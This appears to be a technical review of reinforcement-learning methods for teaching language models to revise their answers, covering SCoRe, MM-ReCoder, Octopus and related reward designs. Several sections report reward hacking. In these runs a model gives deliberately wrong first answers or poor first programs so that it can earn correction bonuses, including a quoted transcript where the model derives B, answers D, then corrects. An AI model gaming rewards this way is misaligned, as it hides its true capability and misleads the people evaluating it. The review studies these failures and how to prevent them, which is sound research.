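After SCoRe training, the models fixed far more answers than they broke on both benchmarks. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, splits as uneven as 29 to 7 or 25 to 5 would each occur about once in 3,000 trials. Self-Refine, a prompting method in which the model critiques and rewrites its answer, lowered scores by about one point on each benchmark.

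SCoRe's main result on MATH is a 15.6-point rise in net gain, from −11.2 to +4.4. Of this rise, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. A model that had only learned to repeat its first answer would have gained 11.2 points by moving from −11.2 to zero. The rise therefore mostly reflects how much accuracy the untrained model lost when it revised.

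Even so, SCoRe did better than copying. The share of right answers the model broke fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. (The paper's figures for broken answers, 15.8% and 1.4%, are shares of all problems.) The model became much more selective about which answers to change, which rewording the prompt had not achieved. The higher fix rate is less certain, because with so few fixes, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. But the SCoRe model made fewer errors on its first attempt, and the ones that remained were probably harder to fix.

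On HumanEval, the net gain rose by about nine points, mostly because the trained model fixed twelve more incorrect programs. It also broke three fewer correct ones. The untrained model had broken few correct programs, so there was less to gain from preventing breaks. The trained model solved two fewer problems on the first attempt.

The HumanEval results also give some support to the idea that training on the model's own errors matters. The SCoRe model repaired 60.6% of another model's faulty programs, only slightly more than the Pair-SFT model. But it gained accuracy when revising its own programs, while the Pair-SFT model lost accuracy when revising its own.

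These results are from 2024, and Google has long since replaced both Gemini models. Recent open models score above 95% on the same 500 MATH problems, which leaves at most 25 errors to correct. If SCoRe still corrected 14.5% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of right ones, it would fix about 4 answers and break about 11, lowering the score by about 1.5 points instead of raising it by 4.4. Testing the method on current models would require harder problems.

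### Which parts of the method matter

Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced one part of SCoRe at a time and retrained on MATH.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
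| No fresh first attempts | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

The model trained only on single attempts had no practice at revising, yet its net gain was −2.4 points, against −11.2 for the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning by itself therefore accounts for 8.8 of the 15.6 points. This model also had the best first attempts in the table, at 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempts beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems in 500, but require roughly twice the output.

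Most of the other differences are too small to rank the parts of the method. Kumar and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Removing Stage I lowered the net gain by 2.2 points (11 problems), and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8 points (9 problems). If these variants changed about as many answers as full SCoRe did, the choice of test problems alone gives each difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, and variation between training runs adds more. The results are consistent with both parts helping, but they don't establish it. They also don't show that Stage I is indispensable, since the model trained without it still gained 2.2 points. When Jiang and colleagues reimplemented SCoRe on a small model, it gained about as much as plain two-attempt training.

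Two other comparisons have better evidence. Training on single attempts lowered the net gain by 6.8 points, and training without fresh first attempts lowered it by 4.2. In the second case, the model made good first attempts but could barely improve them, as expected from distribution shift. Using STaR in Stage II lowered second-attempt accuracy by six points, but first-attempt accuracy was already 3.8 points lower.

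### More samples and more attempts

Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe against extra sampling by comparing two ways of using 32 solutions per MATH problem. Sampling 32 independent solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. The second method solved about 15 more problems in every 500.

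This is evidence that revision adds something beyond extra sampling, which revision by prompting had often failed to do. The evidence would be stronger if Kumar and colleagues had reported a vote over 32 answers from the model trained only on single attempts, whose first answers were better. They count solutions rather than tokens, so the comparison leaves out the compute used to read the first attempt and any difference in solution length.

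When given ten attempts to revise its answer, the untrained model was never more accurate than on its first, and the Pair-SFT model didn't improve after its second. SCoRe's accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

The plateau is lower than SCoRe's first round of revision would suggest. If the model kept fixing 14.5% of its wrong answers and breaking 2.3% of its right ones, its accuracy would reach about 81% by the tenth attempt. The fix rate must therefore drop sharply after the first revision. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the model was never trained to revise its own second or third attempts. Another likely cause is that the first revision fixes the errors the model is able to fix, and most of the remaining ones are too hard for it.

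An experiment with three attempts gives some support to the first explanation. Kumar and colleagues split Stage I into two steps for Gemma 2. They first trained the second attempt while keeping the first fixed, then trained the third while keeping the first two fixed. Stage II followed as usual. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
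|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| After training the second attempt | 17.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| After training the third attempt | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| After Stage II | 23.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

The third attempt improved once the model practised it, so the lack of practice was at least part of the problem. In Stage II, first-attempt accuracy rose from 16.6% to 23.0% while the third attempt barely improved, so the gain from first to third shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0. The paper doesn't discuss this effect. The final model is better in practice, because its first attempt is nearly as accurate as its third attempt was before Stage II. But Stage II undid most of the progress in self-correction that the model had made in Stage I, despite the progress bonus. The pattern differed on other benchmarks. On MathOdyssey, a much harder set of problems, the gain from first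 to third attempt was 1.8 points both before and after Stage II.

### What the revisions look like

The paper includes several complete transcripts, which show what a successful revision can involve. Kumar and colleagues chose them, so the transcripts can't show how common each kind of revision is.

In the remainder problem described earlier, the model's only mistake in its first attempt is in the last step, where it gives the remainder of 192 as 1 instead of 3. In its second attempt, the model doesn't mention this mistake. It repeats the solution up to 4 · 6 · 8 and then replaces the 8 with 1, which is allowed because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. This makes the calculation easier, and the model gets the right answer. The example fits Kumar and colleagues' observation that the trained model tends to write out more steps when it revises.

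Some code revisions directly target the fault. In one task, the program must count the even and odd digits of a number. The first program converts the number to text and treats each character as a digit, so it fails on −12 when it reaches the minus sign. The second program is identical except that it takes the absolute value first.

In another transcript, the model corrects itself within the second attempt. The problem is to find the minimum of (x + 5)(x + 2)/(x + 1) for positive x, and the model's first answer is 6. In the second attempt, it concludes that no minimum exists, then states that it has made an error, changes its approach and arrives at the correct answer, 9.

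A correct second answer can also rest on bad reasoning. In one problem, a polynomial has integer coefficients, a leading coefficient of 2, a constant term of 66 and distinct integer roots. The model must find the smallest possible absolute value of the second coefficient, which is twice the absolute value of the sum of the roots. The first attempt answers 2, reasoning that the coefficient must be even. The second attempt gives the correct answer, 14.

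The answer 14 is correct. The product of the roots must be 33 or −33, so the roots other than 1 and −1 are either ±33 alone or ±3 and ±11. The sum is closest to zero when 3 and 11 have opposite signs and a single 1 or −1 reduces its absolute value from 8 to 7. The roots −11, 1 and 3 achieve this and satisfy the sign condition on their product, so the coefficient has absolute value 14.

The second attempt finds these roots as its first case, but then compares them with two cases that the problem rules out. The roots in the second case, −11, −3, −1, 1 and 3, multiply to −99. The third case adds 5 and 7, which makes the product −3,465. The model gives the sum in the third case as −11, but it is 1. If it had added correctly and still accepted the case, it would have reached a coefficient of size 2, the wrong answer from its first attempt. Instead, its solution states that the sums keep growing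 and gives 14 as the final answer. In Stage II, a checker that looks only at the final answer would give this revision the full reward of 11.

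## How to reward an improvement between the first and the second answer

The second stage of SCoRe gives the model a bonus reward when its second answer improves on its first. The effect depends on which answer receives the bonus. If only the second answer receives it, the bonus mostly gives that answer more weight in training. If the first answer also receives it, the model can increase its total reward by getting its first answer wrong.

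Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right first or second attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With SCoRe's α of 10, the second attempt's reward, r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), takes these values:

| First and second answer | Ordinary reward | Progress bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Kumar and colleagues expected these large rewards and penalties for changing an answer's correctness to steer training away from copying.

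### When only the second attempt earns the bonus

In SCoRe, the first attempt earns r₁ and the second earns the total in the table. The following derivation isn't in the paper, but it needs only the reward formula, which rearranges to

(1 + α)r₂ − αr₁.

The model writes its second attempt after r₁ is fixed, so the term −αr₁ shifts the reward of every possible second attempt by the same amount. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by the gradient of log π(y₂ | x₂), where x₂ is the second attempt's input. That gradient averages to zero over all second attempts because their probabilities sum to 1, so a constant shift doesn't change the average update. This leaves (1 + α)r₂, so on average the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the ordinary second-attempt reward by 11.

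In the table, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right or wrong. The bonus therefore doesn't make the model more cautious about changing answers, because the reward for fixing a wrong answer is as large as the −10 penalty for spoiling a right one.

Multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11 still matters because it changes that reward's weight relative to the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty. The penalty's weight relative to the second attempt's reward falls from 0.01 to about 0.0009. The overall size of the rewards matters less because Kumar and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its updates.

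This suggests that the bonus does less than the paper claims. It doesn't change which first answer is best, or which second answer is best after a given first answer, so giving the best first answer and then repeating it is still an optimal strategy on the training problems. If the bonus helps, it's probably by giving more weight to learning to revise. Multiplying r₂ by 11 should then work about as well, but the paper's ablations don't test this.

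The bonus does change individual updates. Suppose the baseline is the average reward in the batch, and take SCoRe's final accuracies of 60.0% and 64.4%. The average second-attempt reward is then 11 × 0.644 − 10 × 0.600, or 1.08. Keeping a right answer gives an advantage of −0.08, fixing a wrong one gives +9.92, and changing a right one to a wrong one gives −11.08. Without the bonus, keeping and fixing would both give +0.36. A copied right answer thus produces almost no update, which may be what Kumar and colleagues intended. Averaged over many samples, the updates with and without the bonus differ only by the factor of 11, but the individual differences could still affect training on finite batches.

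Normalising the rewards weakens the effect further. At the same accuracies, the second-attempt rewards have a standard deviation of about 2.8 with the bonus and 0.48 without it. If an implementation divides each attempt's rewards by their standard deviation over the batch, the bonus would raise the weight on the second attempt by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 11.

In GRPO, the effect of the bonus depends on how the group is formed. If every second attempt in a group revises the same first attempt, r₁ is the same for all of them. Subtracting the mean then removes −αr₁, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α, so the bonus has no effect.

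If each member of the group has its own first attempt, the bonus does change the advantages. Take a group of eight in which four members keep a right answer, three keep a wrong one and one fixes its error. The fix gets an advantage of +2.6, the right answers that stayed right get −0.25, and the wrong ones get −0.54. Without the bonus, all five right second answers would get +0.77. With the bonus, this group's update discourages keeping a right answer only because another member had an error to fix. Most of this effect should average out over many groups, but it makes training noisier.

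### When the first attempt shares in the second attempt's reward

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards that follow it, since the action may have helped to bring them about. A discount factor, here g, sets how much of the later reward flows back. SCoRe uses g = 0, so the first attempt gains nothing from a good second one. With a larger g, the first attempt's total return is

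r₁ + g[(1 + α)r₂ − αr₁] = (1 − gα)r₁ + g(1 + α)r₂.

The r₁ term no longer drops out, because the first attempt determines r₁. If gα is greater than 1, the coefficient of r₁ is negative. With α = 10 and g = 1, the return is −9r₁ + 11r₂.

| First and second answer | First attempt's return at g = 0 (SCoRe) | At g = 0.8, α = 1 | At g = 1, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1.6 | 11 |
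| Right, then right | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −9 |

In the last column, a wrong answer followed by a fix earns 11, while two right answers earn 2. A wrong first answer is still a gamble, since the model may fail to fix it. If c is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and b the chance of breaking a right one, a right first answer earns more on average only while

b + c < (1 + g) / (g(1 + α)).

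At α = 10 and g = 1, the limit on b + c is 2/11, or 18.2%. For the trained SCoRe model on MATH, b + c was 16.8%, so a right first answer would still earn slightly more than a wrong one. If the model became a little better at correcting itself, a wrong first answer would earn more. Deliberate errors make the problem worse, because the model can choose errors that it can reliably correct, which brings c close to 1.

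When Kumar and colleagues credited the first answer with reward from the second, using g = 0.8 and α = 1, the model still collapsed into copying. This is unsurprising, because the return at those values is 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, so two right answers earn more than an error and a fix. That return gives no incentive for deliberate errors, but little incentive to learn correction instead of copying. The run differed from SCoRe in both g and α, so it can't show which caused the collapse. It also provides no evidence about crediting the first answer with a large bonus, where the more likely failure is a deliberately wrong first answer.

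The choice of g is easy to overlook when reimplementing the method. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1. A researcher who added SCoRe's bonus to such a framework and treated both attempts as one episode would get the incentives in the last column.

### Potential-based shaping

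Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step from state s to state s′. Whatever the agent earns by reaching a state, it pays back on leaving, so no route gains an advantage from the bonus. They also proved a converse: for any other form of bonus, there are tasks in which it changes what is best to do.

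Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle in a set of slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The learning program received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

SCoRe's bonus resembles a difference in potential, with Φ equal to α for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A full potential-based bonus would also reward the first step, from no answer to a first attempt, by αr₁ at g = 1. SCoRe omits this term, which is harmless at g = 0. If reward flows back to the first attempt, though, the model can start with a wrong answer and then collect the bonus for fixing it, much as the bicycle could ride away without penalty. Adding the missing term changes the first attempt's return from −9r₁ + 11r₂ to r₁ + 11r₂. Two right answers then earn 12 and a fix earns 11, so a deliberate error no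 longer increases the return.

The repaired bonus still isn't neutral, because the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends, and SCoRe's bonus in effect gives a right final answer a potential of 10. If the final potential were zero, the model would receive αr₁ after the first attempt and have it deducted after the second. The two cancel in the first attempt's return, and the deduction has no average effect on the second attempt. A fully neutral bonus would therefore only add noise to REINFORCE.

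A neutral bonus is not enough to train self-correction. Part of the original problem was that copying the first answer and correcting it can earn the same reward, and a neutral bonus keeps those rewards equal. Rewarding a fix more than two right answers would favor correction, but if both attempts share the reward, it also encourages wrong first answers. Giving each attempt its own reward avoids this conflict. SCoRe does this by setting g = 0, a choice mentioned only in the paper's appendix. Without it, a bonus of this size would be risky.

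### Other ways to price the four outcomes

*MM-ReCoder*, the method for writing code that reproduces a chart, scores each program between 0 and 1. Its researchers tested the reward

R₂ + f·R₁ + η·1[R₂ > R₁],

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, f sets how much the first one counts, and the last term pays a fixed sum η for any improvement. A decline costs nothing beyond the lower score. Both attempts share the whole reward. The setting is not intrinsic, because between attempts the model sees the image its program drew, or the error message if the program failed.

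*Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) has a model solve a problem, ask itself "what if this step is wrong?" and write one to three alternative solutions. An alternative earns 1 for a right answer and a further 0.7 if the original answer was wrong. It loses up to 0.2 for drifting from the problem, for instance by failing to state a final answer. The original solution is rewarded only for its own correctness.

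*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer a question, critique its answer, and revise it if it finds an error. The first stage of reinforcement learning trains the answer and the critique, and the second adds the revision. In the second stage, the whole response gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus an adjustment if the model revised.

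Han and colleagues describe the adjustment as a reward for successful corrections, but the values they list are all negative: −0.1 for a successful correction, −0.3 for a failed one, and −0.5 for revising a right answer. The −0.5 applies whether or not the revision makes the answer wrong, although they say that breaking a right answer should be penalized more than revising it needlessly.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers, one of which must be right, and has given one of them first. Under each reward, switching earns more on average if the model's confidence in its first answer is below some threshold. For a model that only maximises accuracy, the threshold is 50%. The table gives the threshold for each reward, treating chart scores as right or wrong and leaving out normalisation, format rewards and the drift penalty.

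| Reward | Wrong, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right, then right | Right, then wrong | Switching pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Kumar and colleagues, α = 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 | −10 | 50% |
| *MM-ReCoder*, η = 0.1, f = 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 52% |
| *MM-ReCoder*, η = 0.1, f = 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 52% |
| Parab | 0 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 63% |
| Han and colleagues | 0, or −0.3 after a revision | 0.9 | 1, or 0.5 after a revision | −0.5 | 38% |

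Parab's reward encourages the model to switch even when its first answer is more likely right than wrong. The reward of Han and colleagues has the opposite effect. It also gives the model no reason to make a deliberate error, even though it applies to the whole response, because correcting a wrong first answer earns 0.9 and a right first answer earns 1.

A drawback of this caution is that revising an answer that is certainly wrong increases the expected reward only if the revision has more than a 25% chance of success. Otherwise, the model gets more reward by declaring the wrong answer right and stopping, because the second stage drops the first stage's reward for accurate critiques.

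### What the ablations found

The ablation in *MM-ReCoder* is the most informative because it varies both the bonus and the way the attempts are sampled. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the generated chart matches the original in type, layout, text and colours. In the runs with a shared first attempt, the model trains only on revisions of that one program.

| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
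|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts, no bonus | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Both attempts, η = 0.1, f = 0 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Both attempts, η = 0.1, f = 0.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then both, no bonus | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Shared first attempt, then both, η = 0.1, f = 0.5 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

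When the improvement bonus was only 0.1 and the first score received no credit, the model learned to earn the bonus by writing very poor first programs. Only 64.5% of them ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. Judged by improvement between attempts, this model appears to be by far the best self-corrector in the table, but its final score was only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus. Even a small bonus had this effect because the reward did not penalize a bad first attempt.

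Giving the first score half weight restored the quality of the first attempts, but the model went back to copying its first answer. This fits the rewards in the earlier table, where two good programs earn 1.5 and a fix earns 1.1. The best final score came from training on a shared first attempt and then on both attempts, with no bonus.

Results from *MM-ReCoder* also support the idea that models learn to copy their first answer because their revisions do more harm than good. Before reinforcement learning, the model repeated its code 2.3% of the time. Training without a bonus raised this to 46.9%. The paper attributes the rise to the model's revisions, which on average made working charts slightly worse.

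The evidence for the other two rewards is much weaker. Parab reports that training raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from about 33% to just under 36% with two alternative solutions per problem, but to only 33.4% with three. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 0.18 points. The results tables don't support the gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points claimed in the abstract. Parab describes the baseline as ordinary prompting without reinforcement learning, and no run leaves out the extra 0.7 reward for fixing an answer, so rewarding right answers alone might have produced the same gains.

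Han and colleagues compared their two-stage training with a single stage that rewarded only the final answer. The two-stage version did better on all three models they tested, but it differed in both schedule and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the revision adjustment. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 43.9% after the first stage to 48.0% after the second, though part of that gain may come from the additional training. Ordinary GRPO without the structured format reached 46.6%.

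### Choosing a reward

Separate rewards for the two attempts are the safer default when the bonus is large. But with g = 0, training never rewards a first attempt for being easy to revise, even though a solution that sets out every step may make an error easier to find later. Passing some of the second attempt's reward back to the first could help, as long as gα stays below 1. The one published test of this in SCoRe used a small bonus and skipped Stage I, so the idea needs a better test.

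Raising α increases the penalty for breaking a right answer and the reward for fixing a wrong one by the same amount, so the balance between them doesn't change. A designer who wants a more cautious model has to add a penalty for breaks alone. With the ordinary reward plus an extra penalty of 1 for a break, switching between two candidate answers increases the expected reward only when confidence in the first is below one third. This penalty makes sense where users are likely to act on the first answer, but the model will leave more errors uncorrected.

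When a reward for improvement also applies to the first answer, that answer needs protection against deliberate errors. Training can give it its own reward, as in SCoRe's second stage, or leave its tokens out of the update, as in the first stage of *MM-ReCoder*. Even then, its accuracy needs monitoring. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tracks first-answer accuracy because its researchers had seen deliberate first errors in their own code. It finds no fall at matched training steps, and accuracy rose in every version they trained, including one without the improvement reward.

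A rise in first-answer accuracy is only partly reassuring, since accuracy might have risen further if the model had trained only on single attempts. Two of the methods have been compared with a model trained that way. On MATH, SCoRe's first answers were 1.8 points less accurate than those of the single-attempt model. The final *MM-ReCoder* model scored 83.5 on its first attempt at each chart and 84.8 on its second, while a version trained only on single attempts scored 84.3 on its first. The second attempt scored 1.3 points higher than the first, but only 0.5 points higher than the single-attempt version.

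## Octopus: deliberate first errors and how they were prevented

When a model writes both of its answers in one response, training usually gives the whole response a single reward. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied this setting in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, using an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. In single-pass self-correction, the model writes a complete first answer, a fixed marker and a complete second answer without interruption. With one of the rewards they tried, the model learned to give wrong first answers so that it could correct them. Their method for preventing this is called Octopus.

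### How rarely the model fixes an answer

Ding and colleagues began with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which its developers had already trained to reason. They appended "Wait" to its answers and let it continue. This corrected 0.3% of the answers and changed 0.2% from right to wrong, moving accuracy from 79.8% to 79.9%. Appending "Alternatively" corrected none and changed 0.3% from right to wrong. The starting accuracy equals the model's score on MathVista, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about figures and charts. If the test used that benchmark, "Wait" corrected three of about 200 wrong answers. Because the model had already reasoned at length before answering, the test measures only what further reasoning adds.

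Reinforcement learning with a prompt to reflect did little better. Throughout training, the model corrected a wrong first answer in less than 1% of responses. It also rarely replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, because it mostly kept its first answer. Even at a 1% rate, if corrections were spread evenly over the problems, a group of eight responses would contain one only about 8% of the time, so most updates would have no successful correction to reinforce.

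### What the two rewards taught

To compare rewards, Ding and colleagues took a model they had fine-tuned to write two answers and trained it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights and clips updates by whole responses instead of single tokens.

In one experiment, the model received a reward of 1 for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy of its first and second answers stayed nearly equal throughout training, so the model improved without learning to correct itself.

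In the other, they used a shaped reward, which also depends on how the two answers compare. The reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for two wrong answers and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 steps, the model began to give wrong first answers and then correct them. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse.

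The paper's appendix shows one such response. The problem gives the ratio of AB to AC as 2:5 and the length of AC as 25, and asks for AB. The model works out that AB is 10, checks the ratio and concludes that the correct option is B. It then gives D as its first answer. After the marker, it solves the problem again and answers B, which earns the full reward of 1. The first answer is "deliberate" in the sense that it contradicts the reasoning just before it and the reward favours this. A single transcript can't show how often this happened, but this error didn't come from an ordinary mistake in the reasoning.

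### Why a wrong first answer earned more

In terms of r₁ and r₂, the correctness of the first and second answers, the four values of the shaped reward reduce to

r₂ − 0.25·r₁.

A right first answer therefore lowers the model's reward by 0.25. If the model can give a right second answer either way, it earns 1 by withholding the right answer at first and 0.75 by giving it at once. Up to a constant factor, this reward is the progress bonus from the previous section with α = 1/3, applied to the whole response and with no separate reward for the first answer.

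As before, a wrong first answer earns a higher reward than a right one only if b + c, the rate of breaking right answers plus the rate of fixing wrong ones, is high enough. Here it must exceed 0.75, far more than the model could reach with real mistakes. A deliberate error is much easier to fix, because the correct reasoning is still in the text for the model to reuse.

Normalisation makes the incentive stronger on easy problems. Suppose that seven of eight responses are right both times and one is wrong at first and then corrected. The rewards differ by only 0.25, but after division by their standard deviation, the corrected response has an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others has −0.4. A reward for the final answer alone would score all eight the same and produce no update. On a problem that the model can already solve, the shaped reward therefore trains it only to get the first answer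 wrong.

Ding and colleagues attribute this reward to *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which trained vision-language models to answer, reflect and answer again. But the formula published in *SRPO* is different. It gives 0.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.25 for keeping a right answer and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, then adds 0.5 if the first answer is right. The table leaves out the reward terms for format and length.

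| First and second answer | Final answer only | Shaped reward tested by Ding and colleagues | Reward published by Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The published reward equals 0.5·r₂ + 0.25·r₁, so a deliberate error followed by a fix earns less than two right answers. Adding the extra 0.5 for a right second answer instead of a right first one gives exactly the values Ding and colleagues tested. Their experiment is good evidence that a shared reward can teach deliberate errors, but not against the formula Wan and colleagues published.

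The evidence for the published reward is modest. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that removing the reward terms for fixes, breaks and kept answers lowered its average over five benchmarks from 53.5 to 52.0. Ordinary GRPO averaged 49.8. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the 1.5-point difference came from better revisions. When Ding and colleagues reproduced the method on their newer model, the method averaged 68.3 over seven benchmarks, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 69.1.

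### Making examples of correction from existing responses

Octopus addresses the shortage of corrections by constructing them. Before reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples of the two-answer format. That model wrote the first answers. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the second ones after seeing the problem, the correct answer and the first attempt. It was told to write a complete new solution without mentioning the earlier one.

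When both answers came from the smaller model, its outputs became much less varied, and reinforcement learning improved it less than when the larger model supplied the second answers.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to each problem. Octopus splits each response at the marker and joins every first half to every second half, which gives 64 pairs, including the eight originals. It keeps the originals and adds eight new pairs so that about half of the final answers in the set are right. When choosing new pairs with right final answers, it first takes those that correct a wrong first answer, and uses those where the first answer was already right only if there are too few corrections. It picks new pairs with wrong final answers at random.

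Suppose three of the eight responses are right both times and five are wrong both times. None of them contains a correction, but recombining their first and second answers produces 15 responses that do.

| Outcome | 8 original responses | All 64 pairs | Training set of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Right, then right | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong final answer | 5 | 40 | 8 |

Generating responses takes up much of the training time, so the extra pairs take little time to produce. They are somewhat artificial, since the model wrote each second half after a different first half. GSPO's weighting doesn't correct for this, because it compares the old and new models' probabilities for the second half given the first half it is now paired with, not the one the model wrote it after.

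Recombination works only if the second half makes sense after any first half, so the fine-tuning examples contain complete solutions. This probably favours solving the problem again over finding the mistake, because a second half written after one first half can't address the particular error in another, yet still earns the reward for a fix if its answer is right. In both training and testing, the model is also prompted to produce new reasoning "from scratch".

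Some revisions do refer to the earlier error. In one example, the model must count the years in which a charted percentage was above 4. It reads the 2010 value as 4.1% but doesn't count that year, and it repeats the mistake in a recount within the first answer. After the marker, the model counts 2010, writes that it missed that year before, and changes its answer from 5 to 6.

The order of the halves also matters. Training collapsed when Ding and colleagues let first and second halves fill either position.

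### Keeping the reward away from the first answer

Recombination alone would not remove the incentive for deliberate errors. Correcting a wrong first answer still gets a higher reward than answering correctly twice, so an update on the whole response would make the wrong first answer more likely. Ding and colleagues prevent this by masking, or leaving chosen tokens out of the update.

In Stage I, Octopus masks the entire first answer and trains only the second. A KL penalty on the first answer keeps it close to the fine-tuned model's, much as in SCoRe's Stage I. The shaped reward remains, with a small bonus for correct format, but it can no longer directly reinforce a wrong first answer. In the paper's plots, which measure the original responses and not the recombined ones, the accuracy gap between the two answers gradually widens during this stage.

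Stage II removes the penalty and trains the first answer again, but only in responses where both answers are right or both are wrong. Training on the whole response then reinforces two right answers or discourages two wrong ones. When only one answer is right, the first answer stays masked, because training on it would reinforce a wrong answer that the model later corrected or discourage a right answer that it later made wrong.

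Balancing the training set helps here too. If half of the final answers are wrong, the average shaped reward can't exceed 0.5, so a pair of right answers, which earns 0.75, is always above average. The published selection rules seem to leave a gap on easy problems, though. If all eight second answers are right but some first answers are wrong, there are no wrong final answers for balancing. The rules treat all advantages in such a group as zero, which is correct if the reward depends only on the final answer but not with the shaped reward.

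If Stage II keeps the shaped reward, as the paper's description implies, then two right answers score below average and the update makes a right first answer less likely. The benchmark results don't suggest serious harm from this, but rewarding only the final answer would remove the penalty on a right first answer. This change should do little harm in Stage I, where the term −0.25·r₁ has no average effect on the second answer.

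Another way to protect the first answer is to reward it separately when it is right. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* trains a model to answer, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again. Both answers share one reward, but a right first answer adds a full point. Two right answers earn 2 points. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 point if the opposing argument reached the right answer, and 2 if it didn't. In every case, the model can earn another 0.4 for judging the argument correctly. A deliberate first error can therefore earn as much as a right first answer, but never more.

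### Benchmark results and cost

Ding and colleagues compared Octopus with other training methods on the same model and data. The table shows each method's average score across seven visual reasoning benchmarks and its average time per training step over the first ten steps.

| Training | Responses generated per problem | Average score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) | – | 62.2 | – |
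| GRPO | 16 | 69.1 | 1,428 |
| Wan and colleagues' method | 16 | 68.3 | 1,543 |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.6 | 753 |
| GSPO | 16 | 70.7 | 1,323 |
| Octopus | 8, recombined into 16 | 71.7 | 958 |

Octopus beat the best baseline by 1.0 point while taking 0.72 times as long per training step. It took 27% longer per step than GSPO with eight responses because it updates on twice as many responses. These times exclude the initial fine-tuning and the larger model's generation of examples for it.

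The advantage over GSPO varied by benchmark. It was 2.5 points on MMStar, a broad test of image understanding, and about 1.6 on two other general benchmarks. On two of the three mathematics benchmarks, the methods were at most 0.1 points apart. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so random variation between runs could account for some of the average difference.

The ablations show that the choice of recombined pairs matters more than their number.

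| Version of Octopus | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.7 |
| No Stage I | 69.8 |
| Pairs recombined at random | 68.6 |
| No recombined pairs | 67.4 |
| Initial fine-tuning only | 63.4 |

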